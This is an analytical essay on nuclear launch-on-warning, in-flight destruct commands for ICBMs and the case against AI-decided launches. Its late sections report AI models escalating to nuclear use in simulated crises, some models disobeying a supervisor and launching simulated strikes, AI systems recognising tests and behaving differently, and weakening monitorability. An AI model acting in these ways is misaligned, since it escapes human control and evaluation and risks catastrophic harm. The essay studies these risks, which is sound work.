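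A separate military command could monitor its own sensors constantly and act faster than a president who first had to be briefed. Its role would be the closest to that of the range safety officer. But on Frankel's principle, officers without launch authority could carry out a destruct order but not decide on one, so the president would have to delegate that decision in advance. The delegation would have to be limited to launches that the machine had ordered, because otherwise the command could cancel a launch that the president had chosen.

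Several people could share the decision through split codes. Frankel proposed storing parts of a code at different centres, so that a spy at one centre could not obtain the whole code. The centres could send their parts through different transmitters, and the missile would combine them. The missile could also accept any *n* of *m* parts, which would make the system more reliable. Frankel meant this to protect the codes, but it could also let the centres vote on whether to destroy the missile.

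Suppose five officials each hold one part of the destruct command, and any three parts are enough to destroy the missile. If each official is reachable and willing to stop a false launch 90 percent of the time, at least three will be both about 99 percent of the time. If each would wrongly choose to destroy a genuine retaliation 5 percent of the time, three or more would do so only about 0.1 percent of the time. These figures assume that the officials make their mistakes independently. If all five are watching the same false display, requiring three of them to agree adds little protection. They would also have only minutes to decide.

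Another state would often have the best information. Russia, for example, would know whether it had launched an attack, but if it had, it would use the code to destroy the retaliating missiles. A third country would have less reason to do so, but the attacker could put pressure on it. Garwin and Frankel both wanted the superpowers to cooperate without exchanging codes. Garwin proposed that the United States help pay for post-launch controls on Russian missiles and install them on its own missiles too. Frankel suggested that the two countries share relay satellites, with separate packages for each side's secret circuitry. Giving a potential enemy reliable notice that a missile has been destroyed is much safer than giving it the means to destroy the missile.

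A second AI holding the destruct command could act in seconds and might survive an attack that killed the leaders. Machines already do similar work on test ranges, where Space Force commanders consider autonomous termination systems "the fundamental enabler" of their modernisation plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But determining whether a country is under attack is harder than checking a rocket's position. Two AI systems with similar training data or the same sensor feed might also make the same mistake. And if the leaders were dead, the launch and destruct decisions could both be made without a human. A second AI would be more useful as an alarm that showed the human holding the destruct command why the first system might be wrong.

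### When the launcher and the reviewer make the same mistake

As an invented example, suppose an automated launcher orders 0.01 wrongful launches a year and a separate reviewer fails to stop 5 percent of them. If their errors are independent, wrongful launches reach their targets at a rate of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years instead of once a century.

Now suppose that 20 percent of the launcher's errors have a cause that also deceives the reviewer. All of these get through, which gives 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 a year. The reviewer still misses 5 percent of the rest, which adds 0.01 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.0004. The total is 0.0024 a year, or one in about 420 years, which is nearly five times the rate with independent errors.

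In general, the rate is *w* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*], where *w* is the yearly rate of wrongful launches, *c* is the share of errors that also mislead the reviewer, and *m* is the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer misses.

| Errors that also deceive the reviewer | Other errors that the reviewer misses | Wrongful launches that reach their targets, per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
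| 0% | 5% | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| 5% | 5% | 0.00098 | About 1,000 years |
| 20% | 5% | 0.0024 | About 420 years |
| 20% | 0% | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 50% | 5% | 0.0053 | About 190 years |
| 100% | Not applicable | 0.01 | 100 years |

If 20 percent of errors are shared, a reviewer who caught all the rest would lower the rate only from 0.0024 to 0.002. Cutting the shared errors to 5 percent would lower it to about 0.001, even if the reviewer's judgement did not improve. Spending on separate sensors and links might therefore do more good than spending on better analysis of the same data.

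Shared faults are a realistic concern. In November 1979 the same false attack appeared at several command posts, so a reviewer at another post could have seen it too. Borja notes that the Space-Based Infrared System, the US network of warning satellites, also detects nuclear explosions. If a reviewer relied on the same satellites to check whether warheads had landed, one fault could produce both the false warning and a false confirmation.

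The communications equipment could be another shared source of failure. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the programmes for these satellites and for a set of nuclear-command terminals had not followed some procedures for keeping compromised parts out of the supply chain. In 2015 tests of the terminals, some emergency messages arrived corrupted or not at all. A reviewer might recognise a mistaken launch by telephoning a city that should have been hit, which requires neither the satellites nor the terminals. But if the destruct command used that equipment, the reviewer might still be unable to stop the missiles.

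### Destroying a genuine retaliation

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and destroy missiles launched in response to a real attack. Suppose real attacks come once in a thousand years on average, the launcher responds to 99 percent of them, and the reviewer wrongly destroys 2 percent of those retaliations. The reviewer would then destroy a genuine retaliation about 0.00002 times a year (0.001 × 0.99 × 0.02), or about once in 50,000 years. Even with 20 percent shared errors, it would stop 0.0076 wrongful launches a year, or about 380 for every genuine retaliation it destroyed.

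A reviewer who was quicker to destroy missiles would do less well. Suppose this reviewer misses only 1 percent of the errors that the two do not share but destroys 30 percent of genuine retaliations. Compared with the first reviewer, this one stops another 0.00032 wrongful launches a year but also destroys another 0.00028 genuine retaliations, which is almost one for each extra wrongful launch stopped.

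The two mistakes also do different kinds of harm. A wrongful launch can start a nuclear war. When a reviewer destroys a genuine retaliation, the enemy has already attacked, and in the US case submarines could still respond. Most of the harm from this second mistake would come earlier, if an enemy expected the reviewer to fail and so thought an attack less risky. A 2 percent chance of failure would hardly encourage an enemy to attack, but a 30 percent chance might, as might the enemy's belief that it could deceive the reviewer or steal the code. Real attacks might then come more often than the once in a thousand years assumed here.

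## Objections to putting a destruct command on armed missiles

The US military has used destruct commands in missile tests for decades but has kept them off its armed missiles. Its main worry has been that an enemy could use the command to destroy missiles launched in a genuine retaliation. Other objections are that leaders might launch more readily if they thought they could undo the launch, that the other side might fire back before the command took effect, and that the extra parts might make the missiles less reliable.

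### The fear of a stolen command

Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to put a destruct command on missiles in service. In his book *Command and Control*, which Allen and Levin quote, the journalist Eric Schlosser writes that Strategic Air Command feared the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up all the missiles in mid-flight. General Thomas Power, one of its early commanders, objected that any means of recalling or destroying a missile in flight would let "knowledge agents" "dud" it, meaning that a spy who learned the secret could disable the missile.

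The Air Force already relies on codes to protect the launch command, which is at least as dangerous as a destruct command. Missiles in their silos can accept a coded launch command by radio from an aircraft, as Borja describes. Codes might also keep an enemy from destroying the missiles, but a destruct code would attract much more determined attackers. Any state planning a first strike would badly want to destroy US missiles in flight, whereas no enemy state wants to launch them at itself.

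Frankel thought the codes could withstand such attackers, partly because each would be a random number. A codebreaker who intercepts an encrypted order such as "destroy the weapon" may be able to work out the encryption system and read later messages. A random number has no meaning to recover, and learning one missile's code would not help an attacker find another's.

An enemy could still try to guess the destruct code. If a missile accepted 100 attempts at its 32-digit binary code, the chance of a correct guess would be about one in 43 million. Across 400 missiles with separate codes, the chance of destroying at least one would be about one in 107,000.

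The limit on attempts would let anyone with a suitable transmitter block the real command by using up the attempts with wrong guesses. The target of a mistaken launch would have no reason to do this, but a third party might. Longer codes would remove the need for a tight limit, because a radio link could not carry enough guesses during the flight for anyone to find a 128-digit code. By Frankel's formula, sending 400 of these codes would take a little under 400 watts of transmitter power, four times as much as sending 400 short ones.

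### One-time keys and advances in codebreaking

Frankel wanted to change the codes periodically in case a spy had obtained them. The missile would generate a new code and send it to the control centre. Because an enemy might intercept the code, he proposed encrypting it with a one-time key, a random number as long as the code. The missile field and the control centre would each hold a copy. The sender would compare the code with the key, writing 1 where the digits match and 0 where they differ.

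| | Digits |
|---|---|
| New destruct code | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| One-time key | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Message sent | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |

The control centre recovers the code by applying the same rule to the message and its own copy of the key. An eavesdropper sees only 010011, which could stand for any of the 64 possible codes. If the key had been 101100, for instance, the same message would have meant 000000. Nothing in the message makes one code more likely than another, so no amount of computing power would help the eavesdropper find the right one.

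Most everyday cryptography doesn't have this property. It relies on calculations that are easy with the key and, as far as anyone knows, too slow to do without it. People or an AI system could discover a mathematical shortcut.

Such a discovery could not break a properly used one-time key, because the key's security does not depend on a calculation being hard. It could matter more to the updated design, for which Allen and Levin suggest symmetric cryptography, where sender and receiver share a secret key. This method usually protects many messages with one short key, and its security then depends on nobody finding a shortcut to break it.

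Other parts of the system could depend on ordinary cryptography. Engineers might use digital signatures to check that new missile software is genuine, and most signatures rely on mathematical problems that are hard to solve. An enemy who could forge a signature might alter the destruct circuit without learning a code.

One-time keys are safe only if they are random, secret and never reused. If the Air Force used the same key twice, a spy who obtained the first code after it expired could combine it with the intercepted message that had carried it to recover the key, then read the second code. Avoiding reuse would take little storage, since changing a 32-digit code every day for thirty years would use about 44 kilobytes of key for each missile, or less than 20 megabytes for the whole force. Keeping the keys secret for all that time would be much harder than storing them.

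### Spies, tampered hardware and the disable code

Frankel accepted that no general principle could eliminate the risk of espionage. A control centre at one missile field would hold the codes for only a small part of the force, but a centre higher in the chain of command would hold more. He proposed dividing the codes between sites to limit what one spy could steal. McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told him that this might not be enough: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

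Frankel answered Bundy with the disable code, which would permanently switch off a missile's destruct circuit. Once leaders had sent it, even an enemy who had stolen every destruct code could not use them. Given this protection, Frankel saw no "scientific, cryptographic, or logical basis" for rejecting destruct links on national security grounds.

That conclusion is too strong for launch on warning. Frankel excluded launch on warning from the cases in which a control centre could send the disable code after a launch, because leaders who sent it could no longer stop the missiles if the warning proved false. They could instead switch off the destruct circuits once nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack, perhaps at minute 30 to 35. But an attacker who had the codes would probably use them as soon as its satellites detected the US launch, at about minute 20. The circuits would still be on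 then, and only the secrecy of the codes and the soundness of the hardware would protect the missiles.

Even if the codes were perfect, an enemy could trigger the destruct command through a hidden circuit in the receiver that responded to a signal only the enemy knew. The same part would probably be in every missile. Borja writes that such a feature is almost impossible to detect once it is built into a chip. Isolation from the internet is only a partial defence. In 2008 a computer worm got into secret and top-secret Pentagon networks, probably on a USB drive, and the Pentagon then banned such drives for more than a year.

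The launch system has had weaknesses of its own. According to Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, the naval broadcast system that transmits nuclear launch orders had a backdoor, which was discovered in the 1990s. Allen and Levin reply that chip security has improved greatly, and that Sandia National Laboratories, the main US source of microelectronics for nuclear weapons, has strong physical barriers against tampering. These protections make an attack harder, but Allen and Levin don't show that one would reliably fail.

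Futter distinguishes attacks that disable nuclear weapons from attacks that cause someone to use them. He argues that the United States, Russia and, to a lesser extent, China put more effort into preventing the first kind. This helps explain the military's refusal, since a destruct link is a built-in way to disable a missile.

Countries other than the United States would have particular reason to worry about a destruct command. Futter reported in 2016 that US defence officials were considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles before launch. Russian or Chinese generals could assume that the United States would also look for their destruct codes.

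If only the silo-based missiles carried the link, a stolen command would do limited damage to the US nuclear force. Allen and Levin put the number of deployed US warheads at about 1,770, and Borja counts one on each of 400 ICBMs. An enemy who destroyed every ICBM in flight would still face submarines and bombers with about 1,370 warheads between them. Some of those would be in port or on the ground, but the submarines at sea alone could destroy any country. An attacker would also have to trust stolen codes it could not test. Power's objection is weaker for the US force than for Russia's, which Garwin described in 1997 as much more dependent on land-based missiles, with few submarines at sea.

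### Whether leaders would launch more readily

A president who can destroy missiles in flight may be less careful about launching them. The history of bombers gives this worry some support. Commanders were willing to send bombers up on warning but resisted launching missiles on warning, because only the bombers could be called back.

Frankel considered a more deliberate version, in which a leader launches missiles to frighten an opponent and plans to destroy them before they land. He replied that the previous forty years of nuclear history hardly suggested that anyone would "play chicken" in this way. But no US president in those years could destroy armed ICBMs in flight, so that history is weak evidence of how a president would have used the ability.

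Launch on warning is supposed to deter an attack on the silos, but an enemy may doubt that a president would launch with so few minutes to decide. Frankel also argued that with about 20 more minutes to assess the attack, launching some fraction of the ICBMs on warning would be more believable and so a better deterrent. He cites an earlier discussion of the subject by Garwin, "Launch Under Attack to Redress Minuteman Vulnerability?" (*International Security*, 1979–80).

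In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987), Garwin called launch on warning a stabilising capability for both sides. He did not want either country to plan on relying on it, but thought it valuable as a last resort if the submarines unexpectedly became vulnerable. He hoped the Soviet Union had the option too, because otherwise its leaders might think they had to strike first. Ten years later he warned that the posture made inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear war more likely. These views are compatible, because an option can deter an attack and still be dangerous to use.

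The hope of better deterrence and the fear of careless launches both rest on leaders becoming more willing to launch. That willingness makes the threat more believable, but it would be just as strong during a false alarm. The destruct command reduces the danger only if it destroys enough mistakenly launched missiles to make up for the additional mistaken launches.

| Share of mistaken launches stopped | Increase in mistaken launches that would cancel the benefit |
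|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Whether a tenfold increase in launches is plausible depends on the starting point. A cautious president might launch in 2 percent of convincing false alarms without a destruct command and in 30 percent with one. If the command stopped 90 percent of those launches, missiles would reach their targets in 3 percent of false alarms, up from 2 percent. The command helps most when the president is already quick to launch. If having it raised launches from 40 percent of false alarms to 90 percent, and it again stopped 90 percent of them, missiles would reach their targets in 9 percent of false alarms, down from 40 percent.

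An automated launcher launches whenever its conditions are met, so a destruct command cannot make it more likely to launch. But having the command could tempt a government to automate its launches when it otherwise would not, or to set the machine to launch at minute 5 instead of minute 20, leaving almost no time for an abort.

The extra time might also weaken the threat of retaliation, because an attacker could use it to threaten to destroy American cities unless the president destroyed the missiles. Garwin recalled a similar argument from a 1973 debate with Richard Perle, then a Senate aide. Perle expected that after an attack on the silos, a Soviet threat to US cities would make the president give in, even with the submarines intact. Garwin answered that the president would not surrender, and that the threat to Soviet cities would deter the attack on the silos. The same answer applies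 to missiles in flight as long as the submarines can retaliate.

Those who favour launch on warning may not think its credibility needs improving. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* defends the existing option by arguing that it creates the uncertainty needed to deter a first strike. If that uncertainty is enough, a destruct command adds little to deterrence, and the case for it depends on its ability to stop mistakes.

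### Whether the other side would wait

A country that sees hundreds of missiles coming may fire its own before the other side destroys them. If the United States launched at minute 20 because of a false alarm, its leaders might have only five to ten minutes after discovering the mistake to destroy the missiles before Russia's own deadline for launching on warning.

This limits what a destruct command can achieve, but it is a weak reason to do without one. Russia would face the same decision without the command, and the warheads would then certainly arrive. The command could make matters worse only by encouraging launches that would not otherwise happen. If the United States destroyed its missiles in 90 percent of mistaken launches, and Russia still fired in a fifth of those cases, the command would prevent war in 72 percent of mistaken launches. Such launches would have to become about 3.6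 times as common to cancel the benefit, compared with ten times if Russia never fired after the missiles were destroyed.

The 1971 Accidents Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covers part of this problem. It obliges the owner of a stray weapon to try to destroy it, and it requires each country to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The two countries were meant to send these notices over an improved hotline between Moscow and Washington, which came into effect at the same time. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the agreement created an international obligation to make every feasible effort to prevent nuclear war by accident.

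It is less clear that the agreement covers a mistaken launch. When a president orders an attack because of a false warning, the launch is authorised and deliberate. It might count as an "unexplained incident", but only on a generous reading. The passages that Frankel quotes also don't explicitly require either country to build a means of destroying its missiles. He still found it remarkable that the US government had deployed none in the decades after signing. He also noted that the US arms-control agency's summary of the agreement left out the duty to destroy a stray weapon, as did articles and books on arms control. The agreement has only two parties, so it wouldn't apply in a crisis with China.

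Notification would also work differently in a mistaken launch. Washington could call Moscow at once about an accident, but after a false alarm US leaders would believe for ten minutes or more that they were retaliating. Moscow would be more likely to call first, to say it had not attacked. A real attacker would say the same, so the call might not persuade anyone until the expected explosions failed to occur.

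Once Washington recognised its mistake, it would have to tell Moscow where and when to watch for the destruction of each missile. Frankel wanted a link for this built into the control centres, so that nobody had to arrange one during the crisis.

The size of the launch matters too. The next table assumes one warhead per missile and independent failures. Test ranges require their destruct systems to be at least 99.9 percent reliable.

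| Reliability of each destruct system | Average number of warheads still arriving, out of 400 | Chance that none arrives, out of 400 | Chance that none arrives, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | Almost zero | 8% |
| 99% | 4 | 2% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% | 99.5% |

Even with a destruct command as reliable as those on the test ranges, launching the whole force would leave a one-in-three chance that at least one warhead got through. One nuclear explosion is far less destructive than 400, but it could still lead to war. A country with a destruct command would therefore have good reason to launch only some of its missiles on warning, as Frankel suggested.

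The danger would be lower if both countries had the command. Suppose Russia launches ICBMs at minute 40 because it has not yet seen proof that the US warheads are gone. No warheads explode at minute 50, and Russian leaders can confirm this by minute 55. Their own missiles would not re-enter the atmosphere until about minute 69, which leaves at least 14 minutes to destroy them. US leaders would find it very hard to hold back their remaining forces while real missiles approached. But both countries would have a chance to reverse a mistaken launch, which is why Frankel thought each would benefit if the other installed the system.

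### Reliability and lost missiles

Frankel found that retired submarine commanders were "extremely uncomfortable" with destruct links, mainly because the links would make the weapons more complex and less reliable. They opposed permissive action links even more strongly. If they had to choose, they somewhat preferred the destruct link, since it would not stop a commander from firing and would only let someone else reverse the action afterwards.

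The effect on reliability might be small. If the new circuit wrongly destroyed one missile in a hundred, the United States would lose an average of four out of 400, which would be unlikely to encourage an attack. A design fault would be more serious, because it could affect all the missiles at once. Borja cites a National Research Council study which found that late fixes to military systems often cause problems where parts connect. That finding supports designing the link into a new missile more strongly than it supports adding it to the Minuteman III.

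Sentinel, the Minuteman's replacement, offers that opportunity. Deployment is planned to start around 2030, and launch on warning will remain an option for it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*. The longer the Air Force waits to add a destruct link, the more the link would cost and the more likely it would be to cause faults.

Maintenance would also take missiles out of service. According to Borja, crews schedule work on ICBMs weeks to months ahead, and planners may have to assign a missile's targets to another missile during the work. A destruct charge would add a hazard because it would sit close to a nuclear warhead for decades. A circuit that only disarmed the warhead would avoid this hazard but would give the other side less proof.

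Missiles destroyed in flight also cannot be recovered. After aborting a full launch, the United States would have no ICBMs left in its silos and would depend on submarines and bombers, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. That loss is minor compared with letting the missiles land, but more serious compared with not launching at all. It therefore matters most if leaders, knowing they could destroy the missiles in flight, order launches they would otherwise have avoided.

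An enemy might fake an attack to make the United States launch its missiles and then destroy them. Today, a country that tricked the United States into launching at it could expect to be hit by nuclear warheads. With a destruct command, it might hope that Washington would notice the trick and destroy the missiles in flight. The plan is unattractive because the country would be risking its survival on the Americans noticing within about fifteen minutes. A third country that wanted to harm both sides would risk less.

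### The missing official study

Only governments can collect the evidence needed to answer most of these questions. Frankel found no official study of destruct links up to 1990. He recommended that the US and Soviet governments carry out parallel studies, or that the armed services committees in Congress and their Soviet counterpart commission them. He wanted independent experts to take part, so that the people already responsible for nuclear safety would not be the only judges. In 1997 Garwin was still calling for serious study by governments and independent organisations. Allen and Levin cite no official assessment in their 2024 article. A classified study may exist, but the published case against the idea consists largely of short statements such as Power's and the worries that retired officers expressed to Frankel.

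A new study could test some of the objections directly. Engineers could measure how often a destruct receiver fails or fires by mistake, and security teams could try to break into it. The effect on leaders is harder to measure, but exercises could provide some evidence. Organisers could give officials the same false alarm with and without a destruct command and compare how often they launched.

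## The case against letting AI decide a launch

Most specialists recommend that states avoid wrongful automated launches by never automating the decision to launch. But letting a machine decide would have military advantages, so opponents have to show that the risk outweighs them.

### The case for delegation

One advantage of automating a launch is speed. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own "dead hand", "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the reasoning, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater drones leave so little time to respond that an enemy might cripple the US command system before anyone could order retaliation. An automated system could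 still retaliate, so an enemy who knew about it would have less reason to attack.

The same system would guard against a strike on the leadership. Submarines at sea would survive the loss of Washington, but their crews also wait for an order. An enemy who expected to kill everyone who could give that order might hope to escape retaliation.

Delegation might also make threats more believable. A nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed opponent would probably destroy both countries, so the opponent may not believe a leader who threatens one. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped the theory of nuclear bargaining, compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because only the other driver can now prevent the crash. An automated launcher could have the same effect,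 since it would launch regardless of the damage a nuclear war would do, unless someone programmed it to factor that in.

### How British voters and MPs responded to an automated threat

Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist, and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, tested the credibility argument in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin publicly warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops. If NATO did so, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. Some participants read that an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the NATO action, while others read that people kept control of the launch.

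Each member of the public saw one of these two versions, assigned at random. The members of parliament (MPs) saw both, in random order, because there were so few of them. In the first experiment, the researchers stated outright that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They dropped that wording from the later two experiments to make the test harder.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
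|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO intervened? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes; 20% strongly opposed intervening, against 10.9% | Not significantly | Yes; support for intervening was about 9 points lower |
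| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

The MPs' answers are puzzling because the MPs were more willing to give in to a threat they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

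Compared with Putin's vague warning, the automated threat moved MPs about half a point towards backing down on a seven-point scale. Roughly two-thirds of that shift came from explicitly naming nuclear weapons and one-third from automating them.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz restated the results and called the effects "meaningful but modest". They also acknowledged that the results are difficult to apply, since the researchers had told participants that British and US intelligence had confirmed the threat. A real government would struggle to prove that its launcher was automated, because it would not show its software to an enemy. It might also bluff, and if an opponent only has to think automation reasonably likely, it could gain some of the leverage without building an automated launcher.

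The experiments also test a threat made to protect a conquest, not the threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The threat to retaliate is easier to believe even without automation, so automation would make less difference to its credibility. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves think NATO countries should not automate launches.

### No real attacks to learn from

A machine-learning system learns from examples, and nobody has sensor recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. Designers would have to use simulated attacks, so the system would learn what its designers think an attack looks like. The false attack on US warning screens in November 1979 was a simulation. A system trained on similar simulations might have rated it more likely to be real than the officers did.

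The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of a US first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing view that the United States was aggressive. They say this bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

Testing on real sensor data would help with false alarms. Borja gives a rate of about 8,000 infrared events a year, so a launcher would judge about 240,000 events in thirty years. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that it errs less than once in 240,000 events would take about 720,000 events without an error, or about 90 years of data.

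Engineers could shorten testing by replaying old sensor recordings. But even a perfect score would show only that the system doesn't mistake events such as pipeline fires and space launches for an attack. It might still miss a real attack, or fail in a crisis, when jamming, damaged sensors and unusual military movements might produce data unlike anything in the recordings.

### High averages and unreliable cases

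Tests of general-purpose AI models show that a model can score well on average and still be unreliable in some cases. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The researchers measured how often a model was right on a single try, and how often it would get a whole family right on 16 tries, four for each variant.

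| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The pattern of errors is more informative than the rate. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have got all 16 tries right on only about 70 percent of questions. It did so on 92.4 percent, because it tended to fail the same few questions repeatedly. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt.

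Asking such a model to check its own answer several times would catch occasional errors but miss these repeated ones. A second model might miss some of them too. The 18 models came from three companies, yet 15 of them failed the same variant in one family of spatial puzzles. Together, the 18 models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but made only 11 errors in 324 attempts at the other three variants. A government that gave a second AI the destruct command could not assume that it would avoid the first one's mistakes just because a different company had built it.

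Kelly and colleagues also found that in 8 percent of wrong answers, the model had answered a well-known version of the question and overlooked a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. In unfamiliar conditions, a launch system with the same weakness might mistake the data for a textbook attack, even if they differed from one in a single decisive respect.

### Deceived sensors and reasons nobody can check

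An enemy could deliberately cause an AI launch system to fail. A state planning a first strike would look for ways to make its missiles seem harmless, while a third party that wanted two rivals to fight might try to make something harmless look like an attack. Either could practise on a copy of the system if it stole one. Human crews can be deceived too, but an attacker can't test the deception on exact copies of them first.

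The chance to disable an automated system might even encourage an enemy to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Some teams were given a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of those teams launched a nuclear attack.

If a launcher follows a few written rules, engineers can list the conditions for a launch and argue about whether they are right. They cannot yet do this reliably for a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) states that methods for interpreting these networks are not mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. A president with two minutes to decide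 could not work out why a network produced its answer if specialists with months to study it cannot agree.

Many current models write out their reasoning, which people can check. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

An AI system might also recognise that it was being tested and behave differently, in which case good test results would not predict its behaviour in a real crisis. This would be a particular problem for an AI that decides launches, because its testers could only show it simulated attacks. After thousands of drills and no attacks, it would have good statistical reason to treat the first real attack as another drill. It might also mistake a false alarm in real operation for a drill and launch, because launching in a drill does no harm.

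### Deference, responsibility and irreversible errors

Automation bias undermines the compromise in which a machine proposes a launch and a person approves it, though it doesn't apply directly to a launcher that acts alone, because nobody is there to defer to the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in Petrov's position might simply trust the computer. If officers and presidents nearly always approve what the machine recommends, a state could end up delegating the decision without choosing to.

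The bias could also affect whoever held a destruct command. That person might have little evidence against the machine's assessment until the expected explosions failed to occur, showing that it was wrong.

Another objection is that nobody would be answerable for an automated launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are fairly optimistic about AI in other nuclear roles, wrote in 2021 that "accountable humans" must make the moral judgement to use nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker than the others, because the leader who switched the system on would be answerable, much as a commander is for standing orders. But nobody would have judged the particular case and accepted responsibility for it. That matters mainly before the launch, because a person who will have to answer for the deaths has a reason to hesitate.

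The argument about irreversible errors is stronger. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars or more off US share prices within minutes, but the market recovered. Societies can tolerate occasional failures in automated trading because they can repair most of the damage, which they could not do after even one nuclear explosion on a city. The irreversibility of errors is the only premise that a destruct command directly weakens.

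### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of imaginary rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

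Counting both sides when a model played itself, each model took part 14 times.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 2, both through the accident rule |

The effect of deadlines is the most relevant result for launch on warning, because a launch-on-warning decision always has one. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in only one of six appearances. With a deadline, it did so in all eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a model that looked cautious in tests without time pressure became much more aggressive under a deadline.

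None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. At most, they reduced the violence. They were also poor at anticipating changes in an opponent's behaviour. In two games with deadlines, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's habit of making threats without acting on them and predicted more of the same, but GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear strike on that turn.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It used 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising and how the question was framed. Eight models answered each version five times, for about 380,000 responses in total. In the crisis scenarios, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using them ranged from 8 percent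 for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Some of this variation arose because the researchers used a setting that makes models vary their answers and shuffled the order of the options. Engineers could make an AI launch system give the same answer every time, but that would not make the answer right. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

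Small changes to the question also changed the answers. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. They also cite another study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English, a difference that is harder to defend.

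The two studies probably found such different rates because they were designed differently. Payne's models played long games that one side would win, against opponents who were also escalating. Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions. Neither rate predicts what a model would do in a real crisis, and the gap between them shows how much a model's behaviour depends on how the task is set up. Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced.

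Models may also disobey orders to hold fire. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed their supervisor and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Stronger reasoning did not remove the problem.

### How far these tests apply to a purpose-built launcher

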